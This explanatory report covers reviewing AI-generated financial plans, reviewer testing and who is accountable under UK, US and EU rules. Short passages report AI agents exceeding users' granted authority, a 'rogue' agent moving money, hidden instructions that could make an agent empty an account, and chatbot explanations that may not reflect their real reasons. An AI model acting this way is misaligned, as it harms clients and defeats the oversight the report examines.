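Under the rules in Yadav and colleagues' case, an investor pays no tax on the first Rs. 125,000 of long-term gains on listed shares and share funds in a tax year. Above that, he pays 12.5% plus a levy of 4% of the tax, which makes 13%. All such gains share one exemption, so the Rs. 60,000 gain has already used almost half of it.

The plan's figure was (266,118 − 125,000) × 0.13 = Rs. 18,345.

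The correct figure is (266,118 + 60,000 − 125,000) × 0.13 = Rs. 26,145.

| Calculation | Tax | Left after tax |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's plan, with the share gain missing | Rs. 18,345 | Rs. 747,773 |
| All gains included, under the rule before July 2024 | Rs. 23,516 | Rs. 742,602 |
| All gains included, under the current rule | Rs. 26,145 | Rs. 739,973 |

The client is therefore Rs. 5,027 short of the cost of the roof. The correction stops him from spending Rs. 7,800 that he will owe in tax, though it doesn't lower the tax itself. He has Rs. 800,000 in the bank and could have paid the tax anyway, so this error alone would not have justified an expensive review.

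The second row of the table shows why the reviewer needs to check the rule as well as the sum. The older GPT-4.1 consistently used the old rule in this case and got the tax wrong every time. With the current rule in its prompt, it got the tax right in all five runs. But with a calculator that still used the old rule, it passed on the wrong figure every time. A reviewer who redoes the sum with the same outdated calculator will get the same wrong answer and feel more confident in it.

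### Testing a bad scenario and other options

If the fund falls 5% before the sale goes through, the client will be about Rs. 38,000 short instead of Rs. 5,000. His deposits can easily cover that, so the plan passes the test. For a plan that keeps money in shares, the reviewer should also ask the client about risk again and see how much the recommendation changes. Bakshi and colleagues argue that these retests should be a standard check on AI advisers, and that what to do about an unreliable answer is partly a question of the client's autonomy.

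The reviewer then compares the sale with the alternatives, including doing nothing.

| Option | Tax | Deposits after paying for the roof | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the whole fund now | Rs. 26,145 | Rs. 794,973 | He misses any later rise in the fund |
| Pay from deposits, sell the fund over two tax years | Rs. 9,895 if the price holds | Rs. 242,126 until April, then Rs. 811,223 | Deposits fall below his minimum, and the fund could fall |
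| Pay from deposits, keep the fund | None now | Rs. 55,000 | Almost all his savings are in shares |
| Put off the repair | None | Rs. 800,000, with no roof paid for | The damage may get worse |

Selling over two tax years would save the client Rs. 16,250, because he could use a second exemption from April if the rules stay the same. A fall of about 3.2% in the fund before then would wipe out that saving. Software can calculate both numbers, but only the client can decide whether the saving is worth having less in the bank than he wants over the winter.

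### The decision, the note and the transaction

The reviewer changes the plan and writes a short note. If the client had not been able to provide his broker's statement, she should have rejected the plan until he could, since the missing figure might have been much larger.

| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Sell the whole fund, keep Rs. 18,345 for tax, pay Rs. 745,000 for the roof |
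| Error | Plan used the full exemption, but share sales had already used Rs. 60,000 of it |
| Corrected figures | Tax of Rs. 26,145, leaving Rs. 739,973, which is Rs. 5,027 too little |
| Decision | Change: sell the whole fund, put Rs. 26,145 in a separate deposit for tax, take Rs. 5,027 from savings |
| Alternative discussed | Selling over two tax years could save Rs. 16,250; client does not want to wait |
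| Evidence | Fund and broker statements, client's prompts, current tax rule with the date of the check |
| Check again if | The price moves by more than 2%, he sells anything else, or two weeks pass |

After the sale, someone checks the fund company's confirmation against the note, including the fund, the number of units, the date and the bank account. Indian funds have "Direct" and "Regular" versions with the same investments but different fees and prices, so an order can name the right fund but sell the wrong version. This last check can't undo the sale, but it may catch a misdirected payment in time to recover it, and it confirms that the tax money went into its own deposit.

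### How far software can check

Software is well suited to the tax sum, the scenarios and the final comparison, but it is much weaker at detecting when a correct calculation answers the wrong question. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on building financial spreadsheets and examined why their final answers were wrong. For the 12 Claude and GPT agents, only 13% of the faulty attempts came from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet, while 85% came from misreading the task or from poor professional judgement, which recalculating the spreadsheet would rarely reveal.

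A second AI can help check a plan if it is given a description of what each figure means. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge 162 answers that other models had written from ambiguous data. In 44 of them, the figure had the wrong label, such as a price index labelled as one that includes dividends. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 23 of these when given only the question and the data, and 40 when also given a description of each data field. With the descriptions, it also rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers.

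One check passed 42 of 52 answers that had chosen one meaning of a vague question without saying so. For example, an investor who asks what his fund returned could own either of two versions of it. In one Indian fund, the two versions returned 14.72% and 13.97% a year over three years. Both figures are real, so checking them against the data finds no error, and the reviewer has to ask the investor which version he owns.

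### What the professional guidance asks for

The 2025 *Generative AI Ethics Guide* from CFP Board, which certifies financial planners in the United States, includes a checklist for planners to evaluate AI output for accuracy, completeness, material conflicts of interest and inappropriate bias. Planners remain responsible for the final work. They should be cautious about using AI to develop recommendations when they have limited access to the data and algorithms behind its output, as is usually the case with a general-purpose chatbot.

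CFP Board's code of ethics sets the binding duties, and the guide helps planners follow them. The technology standard covers AI tools, but planners do not have to ask every question in CFP Board's sample questionnaires (CFP Board, 2024).

The Financial Planning Standards Board (FPSB) runs the same certification outside the United States. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Planning* (2026) sets out the oversight FPSB expects at each stage of a planner's work, but does not replace local law.

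| Stage of planning | Oversight FPSB expects | Closest steps above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the relationship | Review AI-written material, disclose the use of AI | None |
| Collecting information | Verify that it is complete, talk it through with the client | 1 |
| Analysing the finances | Validate calculations, look for bias, apply judgement | 4 and 5 |
| Recommending | Let the planner's judgement decide, fit the advice to the client | 6 and 7 |
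| Carrying out the plan | Oversee the work, research the products | 9, in part |
| Reviewing later | Assess the results, validate calculations, consider changes | None |

FPSB also says someone with the right knowledge and skill should review AI output, and tells planners not to put client data into public AI tools. A planner who wants a second AI to check a plan therefore shouldn't paste the client's bank statements into a free chatbot.

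Both documents offer sensible professional guidance but don't report how many errors their checks catch. Their checks don't include recording the planner's own view before reading the AI's answer, or matching the executed transaction against the approved plan. Both documents deal with AI that planners use themselves. When a client brings in a plan from ChatGPT, the planner may not know the model or its settings, which makes the client's prompts more important.

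Many firms had little AI guidance of their own. Moonstone's *AI can assist at every planning stage, but advisers remain accountable* reports that 45% of planners in an FPSB survey said their firm had an AI policy or guidance. PLANADVISER's *AI* covers a June 2025 survey in which 78% of registered investment advisers, a type of US advice firm, had no written policy.

### Methods that make reviewers think first

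Writing down a view before seeing the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. The best evidence for keeping the two judgements separate comes from *Beyond AI advice* (2026). In a comparison using more than 50,000 human choices, it found that combining independent human and AI judgements gave more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide, even when the AI explained its advice. The exception was when people did no better than a coin flip, so a reviewer who is guessing about a tax rule will gain little from writing down her guess first.

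According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing methods reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did, but three of these methods failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In five other studies with a total of 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For the fund sale, a line-by-line tax calculation with a link to the rule would probably help a reviewer more than three paragraphs on why selling is wise.

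*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking reviewers questions about an AI's plan, although the plans were for writing tasks. The 214 participants reviewed five plans and drafts, three of which contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if its most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

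The assumptions group missed fewer errors than the what-if group, but neither differed reliably from the group that just clicked. In the statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, however, the assumptions question made people less accurate than no question at all. That model also reverses which tasks people found harder, so its accuracy measure may be backwards. If it is, the adjusted result would favour the assumptions question. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment is weak evidence for or against the assumptions question.

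Participants in all four groups reported about the same overall mental effort, but they found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, which worked better. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the methods that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A firm that chooses its review screen based on what staff prefer may therefore end up with a less effective one.

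Forming an independent view also takes time. If it adds ten minutes for a reviewer who costs £120 an hour, each plan costs £20 more to check. That is cheap before a pension transfer but wasteful for a routine fund purchase. Rushing is also risky. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts relied more on the AI's estimate when they were under time pressure.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

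A firm can measure its reviewers' performance by adding test plans, some with planted errors and some sound, to their normal caseload. Reviewers should know that the firm does this but not which plans are tests, and someone else must make sure no test plan reaches a client or a provider. The firm then records each reviewer's catches, false alarms (objections to sound plans) and minutes per case.

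The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a similar "mystery shopping" exercise as an option in *Human review*. The ICO more firmly expects measures such as manageable caseloads, documented limits on errors, and a log of every time a reviewer overrides the AI and why.

Catches mean little without false alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as signal detection, the problem of telling real warning signs from harmless ones. A standard measure from that field is

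sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of errors but objects to 40% of sound plans, while another catches 60% and objects to 10%. Their scores are about 1.1 and 1.5. The first catches more errors mainly because she objects more often, and the second is better at telling good plans from bad. The first might still be the better choice for pension transfers, where missed errors are so costly.

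In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. They rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often seemed to recognise the AI's mistakes. A firm should therefore count an error as caught only when the reviewer corrects or stops the plan.

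A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If she catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 69%. Most firms would do better to combine results across reviewers and use them to improve the procedure than to rank individuals.

A firm that records how long checks take can work out when a full check is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* gave an AI reviewer a simple rule for this. Looking up all nine lines of a financial draft took 27 minutes, at three minutes a line, and a missed error led to a loss of ten hours (600 minutes). Checking every line therefore saved time on average if more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The AI reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may not improve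 at the same rate with more lookups, but a firm could run the same test on its own staff.

The planted errors also need to change as the AI's mistakes change. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people checking matches made by face recognition software. With stricter settings, the software produced fewer false matches, but reviewers were less than half as good at spotting them as they were with looser settings. If a firm keeps planting swapped digits after its AI has stopped making that mistake, its reviewers will score well on errors they no longer see in real plans. The firm would learn more by planting copies of errors its reviewers recently missed.

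## Who answers for the advice

Even a reviewer who scores well on planted errors will miss some real ones. Someone then has to explain the mistake to the client and pay for it, and that may not be the reviewer. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or firm to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. A robo-adviser firm is accountable for portfolios that no person has reviewed. An accountant who reviews a friend's plan as a favour probably owes her nothing if it fails.

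### The same bad recommendation from three sources

Suppose the woman of 58 follows the plan and puts 60% of her pension savings in shares instead of the 40% she can safely hold. If shares then halve just before she turns 63, the recommendation will have cost her £19,000. Whether she can recover any of it under UK rules depends on where the recommendation came from.

If a regulated adviser gave the client the advice, the firm had to make sure it was suitable, even if an AI system wrote the first draft. She first complains to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to reply. She can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and whose decision binds the firm if she accepts it. To win, she has to show that the advice was wrong when she received it, not just that the market fell afterwards. A client file that records her mortgage and retirement date would help her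 a lot. The ombudsman usually tries to put clients where suitable advice would have left them, so she might receive about £19,000.

A client has the same rights when a robo-adviser recommends her portfolio as when a human adviser does. No person looked at her case, but the firm chose the questions and the rules. Her claim that the portfolio was unsuitable is strong if she said on the questionnaire that she needed cash in five years, and weak if she said she did not. It is also weaker if she picked the portfolio herself in an app, because a firm that makes no recommendation usually has no duty to check suitability.

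The company behind a general-purpose chatbot is normally not an authorised financial firm, so she can't take it to the ombudsman. She could sue. Mills says consumer law may provide redress for some harm from AI, but cites a 2025 Law Commission report that found the law's effectiveness can depend on the context and that it may need reform. Her £19,000 is also above the £10,000 limit for most small claims in England, so if she lost, she might have to pay some of the company's legal costs.

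| | Regulated adviser using AI | Robo-adviser | Chatbot used directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must ensure the advice is suitable | The advice firm | The robo-adviser firm | Usually nobody |
| Who answers to the regulator | The firm and its senior managers | The firm and its senior managers | Nobody, unless the company is doing regulated business |
| Where the client can complain | The firm, then the ombudsman | The firm, then the ombudsman | The company, then a court |
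| If the firm has failed | The compensation scheme, up to £85,000 | The compensation scheme, up to £85,000 | No scheme |

If she takes the chatbot's plan to a financial planner, the planner's firm is accountable for what it agreed to do. A planner who tells her to go ahead has made a personal recommendation, and the firm answers for it as if the planner had written the plan. If she pays only for a check of the tax figures, the firm answers only for those, and she still has no one to blame for the 60%. She should get the scope of the review in writing, including what the planner will not check.

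### Where UK duties come under strain

The most important UK rules on who answers for the advice are the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty. The regime makes named executives personally accountable for their part of a financial firm, and the FCA can act against those who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including by helping them make properly informed decisions.

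Mills finds that both work while people stay close to decisions, and that the strain begins when AI prepares or carries out the transactions.

| Rules | Operator, collaborator and consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Work effectively | Responsibility may become hard to pin on anyone | The same problem, with less human control |
| Consumer Duty | Works effectively, though personalisation raises questions about fair value | Consent and understanding become harder to prove | Consent given once may not be enough |

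A senior manager can read a sample of an adviser's recommendations and ask about the odd ones. She has much less information to judge a model by if an outside company supplies it, its behaviour drifts over time, and nobody can reconstruct why it moved a client's money. She remains legally responsible, but the regulator may struggle to show that she failed to take reasonable steps, or she may never have had enough control for any steps to work.

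No firm that responded to the review argued for changing this regime, but many wanted guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. Mills thinks the problem could ease, because future models may be less opaque and better testing tools could help managers supervise them.

It is hard for a client to give informed consent to a plan that an AI agent will carry out. If she approves a limit of 60% in shares and the agent then makes thousands of small decisions, she may lose money before she knows that anything has happened. The firm can prove that she agreed to the limit, but her agreement is weak evidence that she understood what could result.

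A Bank of England and FCA survey, covered in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), found that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. These firms don't represent the whole sector, but the finding suggests that the existing duties still fit most of what UK firms do with AI.

### The regulatory perimeter

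The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not. In the UK, a business needs authorisation if it carries out a specified activity, such as advising, in relation to a specified product, whatever technology it uses. The government and Parliament set the boundary, and the FCA can recommend changes.

Much of the woman's plan may not count as regulated advice. "Put 60% in a global share fund" names only a type of investment, and such generic advice is usually unregulated. Naming a particular fund, or telling her to give up a particular pension, looks much more like regulated advice. A chatbot could move from generic to regulated advice in a single sentence, and she would probably not notice.

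Mills identifies several problems with the present boundary. General-purpose AI can influence people's decisions without clearly doing anything that needs authorisation, so people can be influenced without being legally protected. Regulated firms say they can't offer help as personal as AI companies can. AI companies may also start earning money from referrals or paid placement before the rules adapt.

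The gap in regulatory protection arises even before a person's role is reduced to approving the AI's plans. Someone who gets a portfolio recommendation from a chatbot has no ombudsman to complain to, even if she makes every decision and sends every form herself. Human involvement in the decision protects her legal position only if an authorised firm also takes part.

Mills recommends that the FCA review the perimeter within three to six months. His recommendations are for the FCA's board to consider, although Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (2026) states that the FCA "will" carry out the review. He does not recommend extending the perimeter straight away. One option he raises for later would instead loosen the rules so that regulated firms could use AI to give more individual support, if the risk of errors falls. That could help the woman more than restricting chatbots, because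 she would get a personal answer from a firm she could complain about.

### What the FCA has published since July 2026

The six months from the review's publication end in early January 2027, and the FCA does not appear to have published a separate perimeter review. In its public statements so far, the FCA has favoured explaining the perimeter over moving it. Legal 500 reports that on 13 October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that AI and advice may eventually require a change to the perimeter, but that this was a question for society and Parliament.

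Six days later, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. According to COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*, she said the FCA's answer was to make the existing boundary clearer rather than simply expand its remit. She added that only 40% of people who use AI for advice realise they have no recourse if something goes wrong.

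The FCA wants AI companies to tell users about these limits in clear and consistent disclaimers. These would cost little and are worth adding, since the other 60% may be relying on protection they don't have, but they are unlikely to be enough. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, telling investors that a bank had a financial interest did not detectably reduce its chatbot's influence. A disclaimer about redress tells clients something different, but it also relies on them to act on a warning they may have stopped reading.

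On the day of the speech, the FCA also published *AI in financial services*, with examples of good and poor practice at firms. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA document adds no new rules. The FCA expects human oversight to be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise. It found that some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and that staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision when risks emerged.

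The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, contains the most direct statement on accountability. It covers AI systems that can act for customers. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm builds the AI or buys it. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs.

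Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* adds some of the detail firms had asked for on reasonable steps. Senior managers should understand the risks in their area, oversee the AI effectively, and make sure controls and escalation routes match those risks. A manager who has done all this still doesn't know whether the FCA would be satisfied after a serious loss, because the standard will depend on the facts of each case.

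The November statement also covers technology companies. A business that calls itself a technology provider is not exempt, and it may need authorisation for payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* notes that the statement coincided with the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which can renew a user's car insurance. The FCA named no company, and Meta said it had engaged constructively with regulators.

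The FCA asks firms that receive instructions from a customer's AI agent to work out how they will recognise the agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payments. If the woman's agent sends a pension provider a transfer request, the provider may be the only authorised firm involved. It will probably be responsible for carrying out the request properly, but not for whether transferring was a good idea.

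### Duties in the United States

US investment advisers are fiduciaries, which means they must put the client's interests first. The SEC's 2019 interpretation divides this duty into care and loyalty. Care requires the adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of her objectives. Loyalty requires the adviser to disclose conflicts fully enough for her to give informed consent. Both duties apply to a human adviser who uses AI and to a registered robo-adviser.

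Brokers follow a different rule, Regulation Best Interest. When a broker recommends a trade or an investment strategy to a retail customer, it must act in the customer's best interest at that time, but it usually has no duty to keep monitoring the account. The rule applies only to recommendations, so a broker need not check whether an order suits a customer who chose it herself.

This difference matters a great deal for AI agents. If a customer connects Claude or ChatGPT to her Robinhood account and the agent decides what to buy, Robinhood has probably recommended nothing. The AI company would say it isn't her adviser either. The agent could then make an unsuitable trade without review by anyone who owes her a duty to check it.

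Whether an AI company is an investment adviser is less certain. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers those who advise others about securities as a business and for compensation. It excludes genuine publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court relied on a newsletter's advice being impersonal. A paid chatbot that recommends securities based on someone's salary and debts gives much more personal advice. A company could argue that it sells a general tool and that the user chose the topic. Neither the SEC nor a court appears to have settled the question.

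The SEC has mostly applied existing duties to AI. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in predictive technology. Its examination priorities for fiscal year 2026 include whether firms describe their AI accurately and whether automated advice fits the investor's profile. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, likewise reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

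FINRA's oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human validation, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and take steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, but does not require a person to approve every recommendation.

Redress is patchier in the US than in the UK. Clients of brokers usually go to arbitration, and clients of advisers go to arbitration or court. The Supreme Court has held that investors can use the Advisers Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover fees, but not to claim damages for bad advice, so they generally rely on state law for that. The fund that protects customers when a broker fails replaces missing cash and securities but does not compensate them for unsuitable recommendations.

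Federal rules limit what consumers lose when a stranger makes an unauthorised transfer from their bank account. The protection generally does not cover transfers by someone the customer gave access to, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Regulators wrote that exception with relatives and employees in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions.

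Some US banks already hold customers liable if they give AI agents access to their accounts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Rebekah Jurata, nominated for a senior post at the Treasury, declined to tell senators who should pay when a "rogue" agent moves money. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argues that agents should not have access to accounts yet, because hidden instructions could cause them to empty one. Banks have an interest in keeping competitors' software out of accounts, but the risk is real, and a customer could lose far more this way than from a poor choice of fund.

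### Duties in the European Union

MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, requires a firm that gives investment advice to collect information about the client's knowledge and experience, her finances (including her ability to bear losses), and her objectives (including her risk tolerance). The firm must recommend only what suits her and explain in writing how the recommendation suits her. A regulation under MiFID II states that using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability.

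The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said in a May 2024 statement that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. EU law requires a firm to be accountable for every regulated recommendation, but it does not require a person to read each one.

The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act apply only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override their output and stop them. In finance, the high-risk list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI that sets prices or assesses risk for life and health insurance, but it does not include AI that gives investment advice.

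An AI-generated financial plan does not normally need human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. If the same system also scored the client for a mortgage, the scoring could fall under the article, but the advice to take out the mortgage would not. This distinction seems odd, since a bad pension recommendation can cost a household more than a refused loan. One defence is that a client can ignore advice but can't refuse a credit decision, and that MiFID II already covers firms that give advice.

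A client who asks a chatbot directly for advice gets little protection from either law. ESMA has warned investors that regulators do not authorise or supervise publicly available AI tools and that these tools have no duty to act in an investor's best interest. The Act also requires AI systems that talk to people to disclose that they are AI, but ChatGPT users already know this.

### What the AI companies' own policies require

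AI companies set their own conditions on financial uses. The two policies below are contracts with users, so a company can restrict or close the account of a user who breaches them. The policies don't give a harmed client a right to compensation.

| | OpenAI usage policies, October 2025 | Anthropic usage policy, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial uses covered | Tailored advice that requires a licence, and automated high-stakes financial decisions | Consumer-facing financial uses, including investment advice and loan approvals |
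| Human involvement | A licensed professional for the advice, human review for the automated decisions | Review by a qualified professional before the advice is final or reaches the client |
| Whom the policy binds | People and businesses that use OpenAI's services | People and businesses that use Anthropic's services |

OpenAI's earlier policy listed financial advice among the kinds that needed a professional's review. The October 2025 version gives legal and medical advice as its examples, so whether it covers a financial plan depends on local licensing law. In the UK, the policy would normally cover a personal recommendation to buy a particular fund, but it would not cover help with a monthly budget. A business has to know the law of each country where it has clients before it can tell what the policy requires.

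Anthropic's policy lists investment advice as a high-risk use. If a start-up built a retirement-planning tool on Claude and offered it to the public, a qualified professional would have to check the advice before each client received it, and the start-up would have to disclose that it used AI. These requirements do not apply when a business supplies the output only to another business. A financial planner who uses Claude to draft a report meets the first requirement by reviewing the draft.

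Neither policy protects someone who asks a chatbot about her own pension. The rules fit a business that passes advice on to others, but here only the client and the company that wrote the rules are involved. The same gap appears when a customer connects Claude to a brokerage account for her own trades, because there is no intermediary to arrange a review.

A developer whose product gives licensed advice must involve a professional. OpenAI only tells users of its own finance feature, Finances in ChatGPT, to consult one, and they have to find and pay for the professional themselves.

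The two positions are consistent if the feature only helps people explore their options and never gives advice that needs a licence. That limit would be hard to keep, because a user who has shared her accounts will naturally ask which fund to sell. OpenAI also blocks the feature from trading or moving money. This protects her more reliably than the advice to see a professional, because it works whether or not she reads that advice.

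Companies revise these policies often, and they are hard to enforce when millions of people use the models. The policies are still useful evidence of what the developers think is prudent. Anthropic would not want another business to give the public investment advice from Claude without a qualified reviewer, although many people already get such advice from Claude without one.

### Whether a named person takes more care

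One argument for making a named person accountable is that people check more carefully when a mistake could cost them money or end their careers. A planner who signs a recommendation risks her reputation and licence. An AI system faces no such penalty, and the company that runs it may never hear about the client's loss.

The British Steel transfers show how weak this incentive can be. The advisers were licensed, identifiable and liable, yet nearly half of their advice was unsuitable. They were paid for a transfer immediately but faced a penalty only years later, if at all. Accountability is likely to make people more careful only when the penalty is probable and large compared with what they gain by being careless.

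A named person can also take the blame for something she couldn't control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and handed control to pilots who had little practice flying manually at high altitude. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

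A financial reviewer could easily be blamed for an error she had little chance of catching. Suppose a firm gives her 100 AI-generated plans to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than five minutes for each. She sees the recommendation but not the client's documents, and her manager complains when she rejects more than a few. She misses a pension guarantee, and the firm dismisses her and tells the client it has dealt with the problem, but her replacement has the same workload and still can't see the clients' documents.

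Elish argues against blaming people who lack control, but her argument still allows for holding those who have it accountable. In this firm, that person is the executive who decided on 100 plans a day. The Senior Managers Regime is built for such cases, because under it the person who runs the business area is responsible and must account for the steps she took. The reviewer should still answer for her own carelessness, but only if she had enough time, the relevant documents and the authority to stop the plan. A firm that can't show it gave her all three should bear the blame itself.

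The five-minute review is plausible. The FCA found that firms had launched AI tools before setting up any way for staff to challenge decisions, which created one of the conditions for such a review.

### Who can pay for a mistake

Holding someone to account also gives the client a way to seek compensation. An employee on an ordinary salary may not have £19,000, but a firm has capital and insurance, and the compensation scheme backs it if it fails. So the client needs a named firm much more than a named person, and making the firm liable works just as well when nobody has reviewed the plan.

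Responsibility is harder to assign when the advice comes from a chatbot with no financial firm behind it. Making the developer liable would give the client a defendant who can pay damages, and the developer a reason to fix faults that affect thousands of people. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told lawmakers in September 2026 that AI creators should be liable for what they build, FedScoop reports. The EU's new product liability law treats software as a product, but it covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not cover a purely financial loss from a bad plan.

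Cost is a serious problem for this proposal. Suppose a subscription costs £240 a year and a bad plan costs a client £19,000 (both figures are invented). If the developer is liable to one subscriber in a thousand each year, compensation costs £19 per subscriber, which it could probably afford. If it is liable to one in a hundred, compensation costs £190 per subscriber, and it would probably raise the price sharply or refuse questions about pensions. People who can't afford an adviser would lose the most from a refusal. Many of them pay no subscription, so the developer has no fee to cover their losses.

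Fault is also harder to establish than with an adviser, who has a duty to ask about guarantees. If the woman never mentioned hers and the chatbot never asked, the developer could reasonably say that nobody had told it to act as her adviser. Strict liability would avoid that argument but could also make developers pay for everything a user fails to mention.

A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. A developer could be liable when it offers a product for financial planning or lets its agent carry out transactions, but not for every answer to a casual question. This would put more responsibility on the companies with the most control over what happens and leave general information widely available. However, companies would design their products to fall just outside the rule.

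Clients seem to want protection if AI financial advice goes wrong. According to Mondaq, 67% of people in the consumer survey published with the Mills Review were concerned about a lack of protection if something goes wrong. Protection was also the most common factor that would influence their decision to use AI for their finances, at 32%. People in surveys often ask for protection without being asked to pay for it, so these figures don't show how much more they would pay for a subscription that included it.

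### Loyalty and an explanation the client can challenge

A human adviser can owe one client a legal duty of loyalty. If she steers the client to a fund that pays her commission, she may have broken that duty, and the client can complain. A general-purpose AI owes no such duty, and Mills expects that referral deals and preferential routing may develop around it. An AI company that earned a fee whenever a user opened a pension with a certain provider would have a reason to recommend that provider.

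Human advisers are not always loyal to their clients, though. Some sincerely believe in the expensive funds they sell, so they can harm clients without feeling any conflict. Favouritism is also hard to detect in one adviser who sees only 50 clients a year. An auditor can test an AI system on 10,000 invented clients, vary only which provider pays a fee, and see whether the recommendations change. A legal duty of loyalty on the company, combined with regular tests like this, could therefore protect clients at least as well as a duty on a reviewer. Without the legal duty, nobody would have to correct any bias the tests revealed.

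The last argument is that a client can ask a human planner to explain the plan. The planner might say, "I assumed you wouldn't need any cash before 65," and the client can reply that she needs £38,000 at 63. She can correct that assumption without understanding markets, and the correction changes the plan.

A chatbot can give the same explanation immediately and without charge, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced the recommendation. A human reviewer who approved a plan in five minutes may also invent her reasons when a client complains two years later. A note written at the time of approval, listing the facts, the rule she applied and the options she rejected, is better evidence than either explanation.

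Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that clients should know when a firm uses AI, what part it plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. The FCA does not expect firms to explain a model's inner workings to clients, which is sensible because a description of a neural network would not have helped the woman notice that the plan ignored her mortgage.

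Even with a record, someone has to hear the client's objection, decide whether it is right, and have the power to change the plan or compensate her. Regulated firms do this through a complaints process, with the ombudsman above it. This takes far fewer people than reviewing every plan, because they deal only with the cases that clients dispute. But the process usually starts after the harm is done, so it can't replace a check before a client gives up a pension guarantee.
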